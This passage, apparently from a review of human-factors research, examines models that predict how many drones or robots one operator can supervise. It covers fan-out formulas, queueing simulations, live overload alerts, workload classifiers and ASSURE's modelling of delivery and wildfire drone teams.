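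The advantage of separate resources was narrower than the theory suggests. Answering by voice interfered less with flying than answering by hand, but whether people heard or read the question, and whether it was spatial or verbal, made no significant difference. An earlier helicopter simulation also gave the opposite result about the importance of task demand. *Predictive Performance Models and Multiple Task Performance* (Wickens, Larish and Contorer, 1989) found that the rating of each task's demand was the most important assumption a model could make. An analyst therefore has good reason to include both terms, but little basis for giving them equal weight, as the Predator model does.

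### Are resources real, or just another name for interference?

The psychologist David Navon helped develop the mathematics of multiple resources in 1979, but in 1984 he raised a basic objection to the idea. Researchers infer that two tasks share a resource because they interfere, and then use the shared resource to explain the interference. Without other evidence for the resource, the explanation only restates the observation. A theorist can also explain any result that doesn't fit by adding another resource.

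Something like this may have happened in a driving study that Wickens describes in the 2008 paper. People drove a simulator on roads of varying difficulty while doing a second task, which they either heard or read. The model accounted for 98% of the variance in their responses to hazards and 92% of the variance in their performance on the second task, but it failed to predict how well they stayed in lane. Wickens's explanations are that drivers protected their steering at the expense of other tasks, and that they could stay in lane using ambient vision, which that version of the model left out. Either may be right, but he proposed both after seeing the result. Another researcher, David Boles, has proposed a list of 17 resources, and a longer list makes it easier to explain almost any result.

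One reply is to identify resources by evidence other than interference. Wickens required each distinction between resources to correspond to a difference in the brain. For example, perceiving involves areas behind a groove called the central sulcus, acting involves areas in front of it, and sight and hearing have their own regions of cortex. He also required each distinction to correspond to a choice that designers face, such as whether to use speech or a keyboard. These requirements limit how many resources a theorist can invent. But showing that two activities use different parts of the brain doesn't establish that each has its own limited resource.

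Advance predictions are a better reply to the charge of circularity. If an analyst fixes the resources and the conflict values before predicting how much a new pair of tasks will interfere, the prediction can be wrong. In the experiment with two drones, multiple resource theory predicted that audible alarms and spoken instructions would reduce interference with every other visual task. Pilots noticed failures sooner but did not spot significantly more bunkers, so the prediction was only partly right. It was also not entirely an advance prediction, because the experiment with one drone had already shown the effect of alarms.

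Sarno and Wickens ran a similar test in their comparison by also applying the models to data from an earlier experiment. The three models accounted for 56% to 84% of the variance in the new data, but only 10% to 40% in the earlier data.

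## Teams of unmanned vehicles: how many can one operator handle?

The limit of two Predators rested on workload ratings and an overload threshold, both of which analysts have to choose. Time is easier to measure, so researchers who study teams of robots and drones have tried to predict team size mainly from how long each vehicle can run unattended and how long the operator must then attend to it.

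### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before it can work alone again. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced them for ground robots. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) use a timeline to show how fan-out follows from the two times.

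Suppose a drone needs 2 minutes of attention and then works alone for 10. During those 10 minutes the operator can give 2 minutes each to five other drones. Counting the first one, that makes six:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

This is another form of the utilisation test. Each drone takes up 2 minutes of the operator's time in every 12, so six drones take up all of it.

According to Nehme and Cummings, the formula assumes that two vehicles never need help at once, that the operator never sits idle while a vehicle needs help, and that the operator always turns to the right vehicle. The formula also doesn't measure how well the whole mission is going.

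### Adding the waits

The paper *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* relaxes these assumptions by adding wait time, the time a vehicle needs attention but doesn't receive it. Cummings and Mitchell give three causes. A vehicle may be in a queue while the operator helps another one. The operator may have lost situation awareness and not have noticed that the vehicle needs help. Or the operator may have turned to the vehicle but still be working out what it was doing and what to do about it, which includes the cost of switching from the last vehicle. Their revised formula is:

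fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time in this formula covers only queueing and lost awareness. The third kind of waiting happens during the interaction, so interaction time already includes it, and adding switching time separately would count it twice. Nehme and Cummings include all three kinds in total wait time but also leave the third out of the fan-out formula. If each drone in the example spends 2 minutes per interaction in a queue or unnoticed, the estimate drops from 6 to 3.5 (10 ÷ 4 + 1).

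To see how much waiting there is in practice, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The software came in four versions, with three people using each:

- a written table of the schedule
- a graphical timeline
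- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Lost awareness caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waiting during interactions and 35 seconds for queueing. It accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Adding the measured waits to the formula for the harder session lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with automatic firing and by up to 67% with the other versions.

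The version with warnings and suggestions backfired. People fixated on tidying the schedule and overlooked drones that needed their attention. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that this group could not effectively control even its four drones. The group had only three people, so the result could partly reflect who was in it.

It is also somewhat uncertain how much of the waiting was due to lost awareness. The software recorded lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the operator took no action. That included operators who had forgotten to fire, which was common, but also any who were looking at the right drone and thinking.

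### Does the revised formula work?

The revised formula counts a vehicle's waiting time as operator time. That is reasonable when the vehicle waits because the operator has lost awareness, since the operator is getting nothing done. It makes much less sense when the vehicle waits in a queue. If drone A waits 2 minutes while the operator helps drone B, the formula counts those minutes twice, because they are already part of B's interaction time.

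A standard queueing model shows the effect. Suppose the neglect and interaction times in the example still average 10 and 2 minutes but vary at random. If the operator notices every request and never takes a break, all the waiting is due to queueing.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait per interaction | Revised fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 4.0 |
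| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.9 minutes | 3.1 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 2.4 |

The 2 minutes of waiting in the example would occur with five drones. An analyst who tested the same operator with three drones would estimate that the operator could handle 4.6, and one who tested with eight would estimate 2.4, although neither the operator nor the drones had changed.

Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, tried both formulas on real measurements. Twelve people directed teams of two to eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. People scored highest with between four and six robots. The table gives the average times in seconds and the fan-out calculated from them.

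| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Original fan-out | Revised fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

(For two robots, the report's text gives an original fan-out of 2.45, which doesn't match its own measured times.)

The original formula gives an estimate in the right range only with data from eight robots, which requires testing a team that is too big. Its estimates rise with team size because neglect time more than doubles between the smallest team and the largest. People with two robots often went back to a robot before it needed them, which shortened its neglect time. So neglect time, at least as the researchers measured it, depends on how busy the operator is as well as on how capable the robot is.

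The revised formula gives steadier estimates, but they are much too low. Cummings and Mitchell had said they meant it only as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. Even so, an upper limit of 1.8 robots is plainly wrong for people who did best with four to six.

Double counting probably explains much of this. In the eight-robot team, one full cycle of interaction, neglect and waiting took about 136 seconds. Eight interactions of 15.7 seconds each take up 126 of those seconds, so the operator was busy about 93% of the time, and most of the waiting must have happened while the operator was helping other robots.

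The formula and the score also measure different things. Fan-out is meant to be the number of vehicles an operator can keep performing acceptably, while the score is highest for the team that gets the most done. A robot that sat in the maze for a minute lowered the score only if it was still there at the end, but the same delay could matter a great deal for a drone low on fuel.

### Nehme's simulation

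A simulation can represent the queue directly instead of squeezing it into a formula. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built a discrete-event simulation for teams that mix different kinds of vehicle. It works as follows:

1. An event creates work for the operator. A vehicle reaches its target, a threat appears on its route, or the operator decides to improve a plan. Many events can't recur until the operator has dealt with the last one, so a drone waiting at its target doesn't keep adding to the queue.
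2. The event joins the queue, sometimes after a delay because the operator hasn't noticed it.
3. The operator deals with one event at a time, either in order of arrival or by priority. The simulation draws the time this takes at random from a measured range.
4. The program records how busy the operator was, how long the vehicles waited and how many targets the team found.

The delay in the second step depends on utilisation. Nehme assumed a U-shaped curve, in which operators notice events fastest when they are moderately busy and more slowly when they are rushed or idle. Utilisation doesn't affect how long the simulated operator takes to deal with an event once they start on it.

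To test the simulation, Nehme put a game-like control station on the internet, and 74 people each spent ten minutes using it to supervise five vehicles. Their main job was to find objects in the vehicles' camera pictures, and each search took about 25 seconds. One group had five identical drones. The second had three of these drones and two slower underwater vehicles, and the third had two of each plus a high-altitude drone that scouted for new targets.

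With inputs measured from each group, the simulation reproduced that group's average score, utilisation and waiting time to within the margin of error. This is reassuring, but it is not a very demanding test, because the inputs came from the same people whose results the simulation was reproducing.

Predicting one group from another is harder. Nehme used data from the second group to predict the other two. The predictions were good for the identical drones but less accurate for the most mixed team, where the simulation underestimated how busy the operators were and overestimated their success. People in that group spent 27.6 seconds on each search instead of 24.4, perhaps because they felt less rushed, and many handled events in a different order. The predicted waiting time was right only because the errors from these two changes cancelled out.

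Nehme then used the simulation to recommend team sizes and tried out the advice on new volunteers. For the identical drones, the advice was to go from five to four. Fourteen people tested it:

| Effect of removing one drone | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −8.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Average wait | −11.9 seconds | −19.7 seconds |
| Objects found | −1.6 | +1.5 |

The simulation correctly predicted that operators would be less busy and that drones would wait less. It also predicted that operators would find fewer objects, but they found more, though the increase could easily be due to chance. For the most mixed team, the advice was to add a drone, and 17 people with the larger team found 1.5 more objects on average, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

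The choice of four drones also depended on how much Nehme valued finding objects (a weight of 0.6) compared with avoiding delays (0.4). The simulation is more useful for showing designers how an extra drone affects both, which they can't learn from a single fan-out number. Going from one drone to five raised the number of objects found from 4 to 14 and the average wait from 11 to 39 seconds. Going from six drones to seven would add only 2.5% more objects but 32% more waiting.

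### Editing recordings of real operators

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a paper with the same title as the earlier report, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme built a simulation from logs of what each robot was doing and which one the operator was helping. They sorted the robots' situations into 22 states, such as waiting for a new goal, and sampled four things from the logs: how a robot's state changes while the operator helps it, how it changes while the robot is alone, how long the operator takes to move on to another robot, and which robot the operator picks. The simulation joins these samples in sequence to generate new missions.

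To predict the effect of a new design, the researchers edit the samples. If a tool is expected to save the operator 5 seconds on a task, they subtract 5 seconds from that task in every sample that includes it and rerun the simulation.

The researchers tested this on 64 people in a version of the maze task. To pick up an object, the operator had to find an American city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a camera picture. One group of 16 used a basic system. The second group also had software that suggested cities and was right 70 to 75% of the time, the third had robots that could choose their own goals after waiting 15 seconds, and the fourth had both. The researchers built the model from the basic group's data alone and used it to predict the results of the other three groups.

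All the predictions for the group with city suggestions fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the observed averages. The model did less well with robots that chose their own goals. It predicted that people with two robots would lose fewer than they did. Crandall and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the robots too much, which the model could not represent. For the group with both aids, the model overestimated the number of objects collected at every team size, though only the four-robot prediction fell outside the interval.

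These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly lenient. With 16 people in each group, the intervals were wide, and neither aid alone produced a statistically significant improvement over the basic system. A model that predicted no improvement might have passed much of the same test. The researchers also corrected each prediction by the model's error for the basic group. And because they built a separate model for each team size, they tested predictions about design changes but not whether data from four robots can predict what happens with eight.

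A third experiment, in the Crandall and Cummings report, had worse results. The researchers used the model to search for the best order in which to attend to eight robots, and it predicted that this order would greatly reduce robot losses. Twelve people then used a version of the system in which software picked the next robot for them. They collected significantly fewer objects than the model had predicted and scored no better than when they chose for themselves.

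The main reason was that each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer, because people who hadn't chosen the robot themselves needed time to understand its situation. The model's predictions fitted well once the longer times were entered, but a designer could not have known about the extra 1.6 seconds without running the experiment. The researchers also had to update the model's search times before testing it, because a computer upgrade had changed how the mouse's scroll wheel responded and made finding cities much faster.

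Small errors like these matter because waiting time is sensitive to the time per task. In Nehme's simulation, a 20% error in the average search time led to an error of about 25% in the predicted wait.

### When time is the limit and when it isn't

The formulas and both simulations mostly treat vehicles as independent, which they wouldn't be in the coastline search. If a storm reaches five drones together and each needs a 2-minute change of route, the last drone waits 8 minutes and the average wait is 4 minutes, even though those changes would occupy the operator for only 10 minutes of an hour, a utilisation of 17%. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover vehicles that cooperate. Cooperation would also cause several drones to need the operator at once, because one drone's discovery can change the plans of all the others.

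The assumption that operators deal with vehicles one at a time suits difficult decisions better than tasks that people can easily combine, and Nehme says the simulation isn't suitable for practised manual tasks. Operators can also treat several vehicles as a group. If one command sends all five drones around the storm, the operator needs 2 minutes instead of 10, and a model that assumes each drone is handled separately will underestimate how many the operator can manage.

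The biggest simplification is using time to represent attention, memory and judgement. Like utilisation, interaction time does not measure the quality of decisions. If the operator in the first example barely looked at the routes and so took 1 minute instead of 2, the fan-out would rise from 6 to 11. The simulations are better in this respect because they also measure performance, but they can only reproduce the accuracy that people showed under the conditions in which it was measured.

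A time model identifies the real limit when requests arrive faster than the operator can handle them and speeding up the work helps about as much as the model predicts. For example, the city suggestions saved about 5 seconds per search, and the number of objects collected rose roughly as predicted.

In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, most of the waiting caused by lost awareness built up while the operator wasn't doing anything else. The operator had time to help but wasn't paying attention, or didn't remember which drone would need something next. Measuring this problem in seconds makes it look like a shortage of time, so a designer might make tasks quicker when an alert would help more.

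Which remedy works better may depend on the size of the team. In Nehme's simulations, alerts that made operators react 5 seconds sooner reduced waiting mainly in small teams, while making each search 5 seconds shorter helped mainly in large ones. With five identical drones, queueing made up 72% of the simulated waiting and lost awareness only 28%, nearly the reverse of what Cummings and Mitchell measured with four. The tasks were different, and Nehme's split depends on the assumed U-shaped curve, for which the evidence is weak at low workloads. One group of less busy operators reacted more slowly than moderately busy people, as the curve predicts, but another reacted faster.

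### Is 70% utilisation the ceiling?

Cummings and Mitchell state that several studies have found significantly worse performance among operators who are busy more than 70% of the time. The figure has since become a rule of thumb, and Saephan and Sadler used it for their air taxi pilots. Nehme took it from a 2007 study by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain and from David Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, and used it as a limit when searching for the best team. Nehme excluded teams of six or seven identical drones because the simulation predicted that they would push operators past that limit.

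Nehme's own data give the ceiling some support. Nehme divided the 74 people's sessions into 2.5-minute periods and compared scores by how busy people were. They did worse when they were busy 70 to 80% of the time than when busy 60 to 70%, and the harm was clearest at 80 to 90%, where scores were also lower than at 40 to 50%.

But nobody assigned these people to be more or less busy. Someone who is bad at finding objects spends longer on each search, so they are busier and find fewer objects. This could explain some of the link between high utilisation and low scores, in which case giving the same people less work would help less than the data suggest.

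The 70% figure is also ambiguous because studies count different activities as utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell include perceiving and thinking as well as acting. Nehme counted only the time people spent using the controls and left out monitoring, and Saephan and Sadler counted only radio calls. An operator at 70% on one measure could be well above or below it on another.

Queueing theory gives no reason to pick 70% either. In the model used for the air taxis, the average wait rises steeply as operators get busier, but it doesn't jump at 70%. Waits can also differ at the same utilisation. Nehme simulated three drones whose searches took 28 seconds on average, then made one drone's searches longer and another's shorter by the same amount. The operator was just as busy, but the drones waited longer once the averages were further apart than about 17, 28 and 39 seconds.

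The maze experiment is a partial counterexample. By the same rough calculation that gave 93% for eight robots, operators were busy about 74% of the time with two robots, 84% with four and 90% with six. They scored best with four to six robots, well past the supposed ceiling, although each robot also waited longer.

Keeping the operator busy no more than 70% of the time seems a reasonable safety margin for an early design. A better limit would be based on how long a vehicle can safely wait. In the queueing example, five drones keep the operator busy 72% of the time and wait 2 minutes on average. That may be fine for drones that can circle until someone is free. If they need an answer within a minute, even four drones are too many, although they keep the operator busy only 60% of the time.

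## Predicting overload while the operator works

The time a drone can safely wait for its operator changes during a mission. A drone crossing open sea may need nothing for ten minutes, while one heading into a storm may need a new route within thirty seconds. Fan-out formulas use averages, so a designer can use them to work out that five drones are too many, but they can't predict when a particular drone is about to be in trouble. Two groups have run a performance model during the mission and used its output to help the operator.

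### Turning fan-out into a moving estimate

Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, describe a model from the US Naval Research Laboratory that estimates whether a drone will enter a hazard area before the operator deals with it. A drone that enters one takes damage, so the model predicts a failure that researchers can count, not a score on a workload scale. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, explain how its three predictors correspond to parts of the fan-out formula:

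| Part of fan-out | What the live model measures |
|---|---|
| Neglect time | Time from when the drone's path first crosses a hazard to when the drone will reach it |
| Waiting because of lost awareness | How long the operator took to look at the objects involved |
| Waiting in a queue | How many times the operator's eyes rested on unrelated objects |

An eye tracker supplies the last two. The program recalculates the probability of damage every half second. When the probability passes a set level, the hazard flashes blue on the operator's map, but the operator still decides how to respond.

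In the experiments, one person supervised five identical drones on a control station much like Nehme's. The drones flew in straight lines to their targets, where the operator searched a camera picture for an object such as a ship. The map had 18 hazards, and every four seconds one jumped to a new place, though never to within about 50 pixels of a drone. The drones moved at 5.2 pixels a second, so a new hazard could leave the operator as little as ten seconds to change the route. During a picture search the operator couldn't change any routes, but the other drones kept flying.

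Breslow and colleagues report that the model generalised well to variants of this task, and that its alerts halved the damage compared with no alerts. Few of the design-stage models have a demonstrated practical benefit like this. But the reduction in damage doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because when an operator saves a drone after an alert, nobody can tell whether the operator would have saved it anyway.

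It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from modelling the operator. Gartenberg and colleagues first compared the model's alerts with alerts that were triggered in the same way but made a randomly chosen hazard flash. In this test with 22 students, drones took damage an average of 1.9 times with the correct alerts and 4.0 times with the random ones. Random flashes distract the operator, so this mainly shows that an alert has to point to the right place.

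Their next experiment, with 45 students, was a harder test. It compared the model with a rule of flashing the hazard as soon as a drone's path crosses it, which needs no eye tracker.

| Average | Model's alert | Immediate alert |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the drone could reach the hazard | 26.8 seconds | 40.9 seconds |
| Times drones took damage | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Time from looking at the alert to acting | 5.5 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
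| Times people looked, then dealt with something else first | 5.3 | 12.2 |

The difference in damage wasn't statistically significant, so the simple rule did about as well as the model. Results also vary a lot between groups of this size. Operators with the same model-based alert had 1.9 incidents in one experiment and 3.8 in the other.

The two kinds of alert led to different mistakes. With the immediate alert, people more often saw the problem, put it off and didn't get back to it in time. With the model's later alert, they seemed more likely never to look at the problem, though that difference was only marginally significant. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest late alerts for complex jobs that strain memory and early ones for simpler jobs. The eye tracker might also be more useful with fifty drones, when an alert for every crossing would keep the map flashing, but these experiments didn't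 test that many.

### Telling the operator which robot to help

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) went further and computed which robot the operator should help next. This is the maze experiment in which software picked the robot but the predicted gains didn't appear.

With eight robots, operators tended to send too many into the building and then spent the last minute hurrying them out carrying nothing. They could have matched the scores of six-robot teams by leaving some robots outside, but only three of the 16 operators did so.

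To find a better strategy, the researchers changed only the part of their maze simulation that determines which robot the operator picks. A plan ranked four situations in which a robot might need help, such as waiting for a goal, and the ranking could change every minute. That gives 24 possible rankings for each of the eight minutes, or about 110 billion plans. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best plans from a small population and repeatedly mixes and alters the rest. The winning plan gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes. The model predicted that operators who followed it would collect more than one extra object, lose fewer than half as many robots and score nearly three points more.

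Twelve people then tried three versions of the system, all with eight robots:

| Version | Who picks the next robot | Choices that matched the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator | About 50% |
| Guided | The operator, with recommended robots highlighted | About 60% |
| Automatic | The software, when the operator clicks "Next" | More than 95% |

Choosing at random would match the plan about 30% of the time. Scores were slightly lower in the automatic version, but the three versions didn't differ significantly.

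People spent an extra 1.6 seconds on each robot they hadn't chosen themselves, and a rough calculation shows why this delay mattered so much. At about 16 seconds per interaction, a busy operator can fit 30 interactions into eight minutes. Adding 1.6 seconds to each reduces that to about 27. If fetching an object takes two or three interactions, the operator fetches at least one fewer object, which roughly cancels the gain expected from the plan.

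The researchers had assumed that interaction times would stay the same under a new plan, but imposing the plan changed them. Crandall and colleagues found that halving or doubling the time people took to switch between robots didn't change which plan worked best in the simulation, but large changes in the time they took to search the map did. Someone much faster or slower than average at searching should therefore follow a different plan, even if the averages are correct. The software responded to what the robots were doing but didn't adjust to the operator's pace, whereas the Navy's model at least takes into account where the individual operator is looking.

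Crandall and colleagues concluded that predictions should guide operators' choices rather than dictate them. Eight of the 12 people liked the guided version best, and eight liked the automatic version least, often because they couldn't choose the robot they wanted. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed. But people rated their workload lowest in the automatic version, and three quarters of them didn't think the recommendations were ideal or important.

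The case for guidance therefore rests less on the scores than on the argument that an operator who is free to ignore the model can limit the damage if it is wrong. That seems right, but only if operators can tell a bad recommendation from a good one they dislike. For example, the plan was right that they were sending in too many robots.

### Estimating workload from the body

Other researchers try to detect overload from signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity. They train a program on signals recorded in easy and hard conditions, then use it to estimate workload from new recordings. This is only useful in practice if the program works for people and tasks that weren't in the training recordings.

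Classifiers that predict overload can fail badly on tasks they weren't trained on. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) recorded 83 people across a memory test, a driving simulator and two video games. They scored their classifier by how reliably it ranked harder conditions above easier ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached up to 0.87 with all the signals combined and 0.83 with eye tracking alone, but only 0.62 with heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals. When they left the application being tested out of the training data, the classifier's performance collapsed in some cases.

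Workload is also especially hard to measure when someone supervises several drones. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025) reviewed programs that estimate workload from electrical activity in the brain in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*. The best programs were significantly less accurate when people did several tasks at once, at least in studies that defined workload by the amount of work assigned. Some claims of live measurement need checking. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) points out that one "real-time" estimate was a simulation that researchers ran after collecting the data.

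The results for new people look better. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, tried to forecast workload 1, 2 and 4 minutes ahead, to give a system time to respond. Most earlier forecasts covered no more than the next 5 seconds. In the experiment, 64 people wearing sensors supervised a simulated drone while tracking a target, watching gauges, managing fuel and answering the radio. The researchers tested each forecast on a person whose data they had left out of training.

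Given four minutes of history, the forecasts of visual, auditory, cognitive and overall workload all reached average correlations above 0.5, even four minutes ahead. They also did better than simply assuming that workload would stay the same.

The timetable may have helped, however. Each session had seven 7.5-minute periods of low, normal or high workload, and no two periods in a row were alike. An operator who had been in a high-workload period for the past four minutes therefore had at most three and a half minutes of it left. A program could learn to forecast a drop four minutes ahead from the schedule alone, but real missions don't follow such a schedule.

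Another problem is that these programs learn from labels that describe the demand of the task. Oppelt and colleagues labelled their recordings by task difficulty. Giolando and Adams used workload values from IMPRINT Pro, a version of the simulation tool that analysts had used for the Predator. With either kind of label, an expert and a struggling beginner are assigned the same workload for the same period. Overload also depends on the operator's capacity, so a program can match these labels closely without detecting which operator is about to fail.

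In *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions*, Heard, Baskaran and Adams (2022) came closer to that by forecasting a supervisor's performance up to five minutes ahead. Their program still started from workload estimates trained on IMPRINT Pro values, but they could check its forecasts against what people did. They report that tailoring the program to each person made it more accurate, as Kondraske's emphasis on individual capacities would suggest.

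### Which resource ran out?

To choose how to help an overloaded operator, the system must identify the limiting resource as well as detect the overload. In the coastline search, a spoken weather report would help an operator who has no visual attention to spare. An operator overloaded with decisions needs fewer choices, and the report would be one more thing to think about. Similarly, Heard and colleagues note that an audible alert can make things worse for someone already overloaded with talking, so the system should delay it or show it on the screen.

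The Navy's model doesn't identify the limiting resource either. It counts glances at unrelated objects the same way whether the operator is working through a queue or daydreaming. That may not matter for an alert, which only has to show which drone is in danger. But a system that takes over some of the operator's work has to select which tasks to take, and that choice depends on which resource is limiting the operator.

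Giolando and Adams forecast each kind of workload separately, but this doesn't show that their program can tell them apart. Their estimates of cognitive and visual workload both use pupil size and blink timing. In the high-workload periods, the tracking, gauge, fuel and radio tasks all became more demanding together, so a program that detected only overall workload could do reasonably well on every forecast. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a cockpit guidance system that responds to a pilot's workload, uses brain imaging instead of pupil size. Its developers knew of no open-source tool that could reliably distinguish different kinds of mental processing using live pupil measurements.

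Measures taken from brain signals can also be hard to separate. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, estimated five mental states from the brain activity of 17 air traffic controllers: workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort. They found more connections between these states when controllers performed best. But they measured effort as the strength of one brain rhythm at the front of the head, and workload as that strength divided by the strength of another rhythm. These two measures will often rise together simply because of how the researchers defined them.

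Their performance score is also questionable. It divides an expert's rating of the controller by the controller's self-rating, and then by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. If two controllers answer equally fast, one with a 3 from the expert and a self-rating of 2 scores higher than one with a 5 on both ratings.

As with Kondraske's method, researchers could test the diagnosis directly by acting on it. When the program indicates a shortage of visual attention, they could reduce the load on visual attention on some occasions and on memory on others, and see which helps more.

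## Commercial drone fleets and robot swarms: testing large ratios

Few of the experiments so far gave one person more than eight vehicles, but a delivery company may want one person to watch a hundred. US rules for small drones forbid flying more than one at a time without a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know what could safely replace that ban, so it commissioned a study called A26 from ASSURE, a group of universities that researches drone safety.

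ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) began with a review of about 100 earlier papers. The largest team in those papers had 20 vehicles, and no paper tested people with real drones on the kind of mission companies are planning. The researchers therefore simulated both the operator and the drones.

### Two kinds of team

ASSURE modelled one loosely coupled task, in which each drone has its own goal and can reach it without the others, and one tightly coupled task, in which the drones have to coordinate to reach a shared goal.

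In the loosely coupled task, parcel delivery, one supervisor in a comfortable control room watches up to 100 identical drones fly out and back. The tightly coupled task is fighting a wildfire by burning off vegetation along a ridge. Some drones drop small balls that start fires and others keep watch. The supervisor directs up to 11 drones in rough country while talking to the rest of the crew. The researchers broke both jobs down into component tasks and found that the fire supervisor has nearly twice as many different ones. Many of the extra opportunities for error come from communicating with teammates and commanding two types of drone at once.

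### A hundred delivery drones

The researchers built their models in IMPRINT Pro, a version of the tool used for the Predator simulations. By default, it adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone, which they thought was unrealistic for someone scanning a large fleet. They used a logarithmic function instead, so that each extra drone adds less workload than the one before. Going from 50 drones to 100 then adds no more workload than going from 5 to 10.

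That seems a better guess than a straight line, but it is still a guess. The researchers found no suitable data on people supervising more than about 10 to 15 vehicles, so the model largely assumes how workload grows with fleet size.

The simulated supervisor works a shift with breaks. At the start of each working period the drones launch in waves, and towards the end the supervisor takes on only flights that will finish in time. The model covers the flight out and back but not take-off, landing or the delivery itself. The number of drones in the air can be lower than the "maximum number of drones". If 100 drones launch one at a time, 30 seconds apart, the launch takes 50 minutes. No flight lasts more than 20 minutes, so only about 40 can be flying together during that time.

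The researchers tried 355 combinations of fleet size, launch pattern and shift length, and ran each 25 times. The length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference to workload. The number of drones and the number launched at once had the largest effects, but most effects were small or close to zero.

ASSURE nevertheless calls the number of drones a primary driver of workload. The effects were statistically significant, but a modeller can make almost any simulated difference significant by running the program more times. The size of the effect is more informative, and here it depends heavily on the logarithmic curve.

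### When something goes wrong

The researchers described more than 30 unexpected events that could affect deliveries and modelled three of them. In the best case, the supervisor passes the problem to a colleague who specialises in unexpected events. In the worst case, the supervisor deals with it alone.

| Event | Passed to a colleague | Handled by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its control link | Small rise in workload | Larger rise |
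| Two aircraft collide | Small rise | Larger rise |
| Emergency in the airspace | Brief rise, then a large fall | Smaller fall |

In the last row, the model predicts that an emergency makes the supervisor's job easier, especially with the largest fleet. This looks odd, but it follows from the arithmetic. When a rescue helicopter needs the airspace, for example, drones have to land or be handed to someone else, so the supervisor has fewer left to watch. The result shows that a workload score is a poor measure of how much is at stake.

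The model also allows only one event at a time, and the supervisor finishes handling it before returning to the other drones. Industry experts told the researchers to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, and said the drones would resolve most of these themselves. If 100 drones flew ten hours a day, the fleet would have about one event every 42 minutes. Events would then rarely overlap, except during a storm or a network failure.

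Passing problems on also moves the workload to someone the study didn't model. If ten supervisors with 100 drones each shared one specialist, their drones together would have an event about every four minutes. Even if the drones resolved three quarters of these themselves, the specialist would get a new case every 17 minutes, and some cases could take longer than that to resolve. ASSURE also recommends a "watch supervisor" to check that the others are paying attention. Counting the specialist and the watch supervisor, a control room with one supervisor per 100 drones would have fewer than 100 drones per person.

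### Tired supervisors and burning ridges

The researchers modeled mind-wandering by cutting the supervisor's workload by 10% for either 30 seconds or two minutes and making each scan of the drones take longer. This affected overall workload less than they expected. As with the Predator pilot who ignores the radio, a lower workload here does not mean that the operation is going well.

The researchers simulated delivery supervisors who had slept between two and eight hours on each of the last four nights, and found that fatigue had a negligible effect on workload. The fatigue software makes a tired person slower but doesn't make each task more demanding, so the harm shows up in how long tasks take. The result therefore doesn't show that two hours' sleep is enough. In the wildfire model, tired supervisors took longer over their tasks, while their workload hardly changed. The researchers suggested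 looking at completion times and accuracy in future.

The wildfire model gave much higher workloads. Team size had the most effect, and workload was often in the overload range even with four drones. The researchers suspected from their field experience that these estimates were too high. They hadn't modelled unexpected events in this task, which would presumably have raised the estimates further.

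ASSURE had planned to test people in a simulator but cancelled the tests in September 2021 to make room for more modelling, partly because no suitable system was available. Its researchers say that all the results need checking in realistic tests with real drones and trained supervisors. They also list many things the models leave out, including take-off and landing, handovers between supervisors, several problems at once, frequent communication dropouts, and catching up after a distraction. The models can help researchers choose what to test, but they don't establish that one person can safely supervise 100 delivery drones, or that four drones are too many at a wildfire.

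### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

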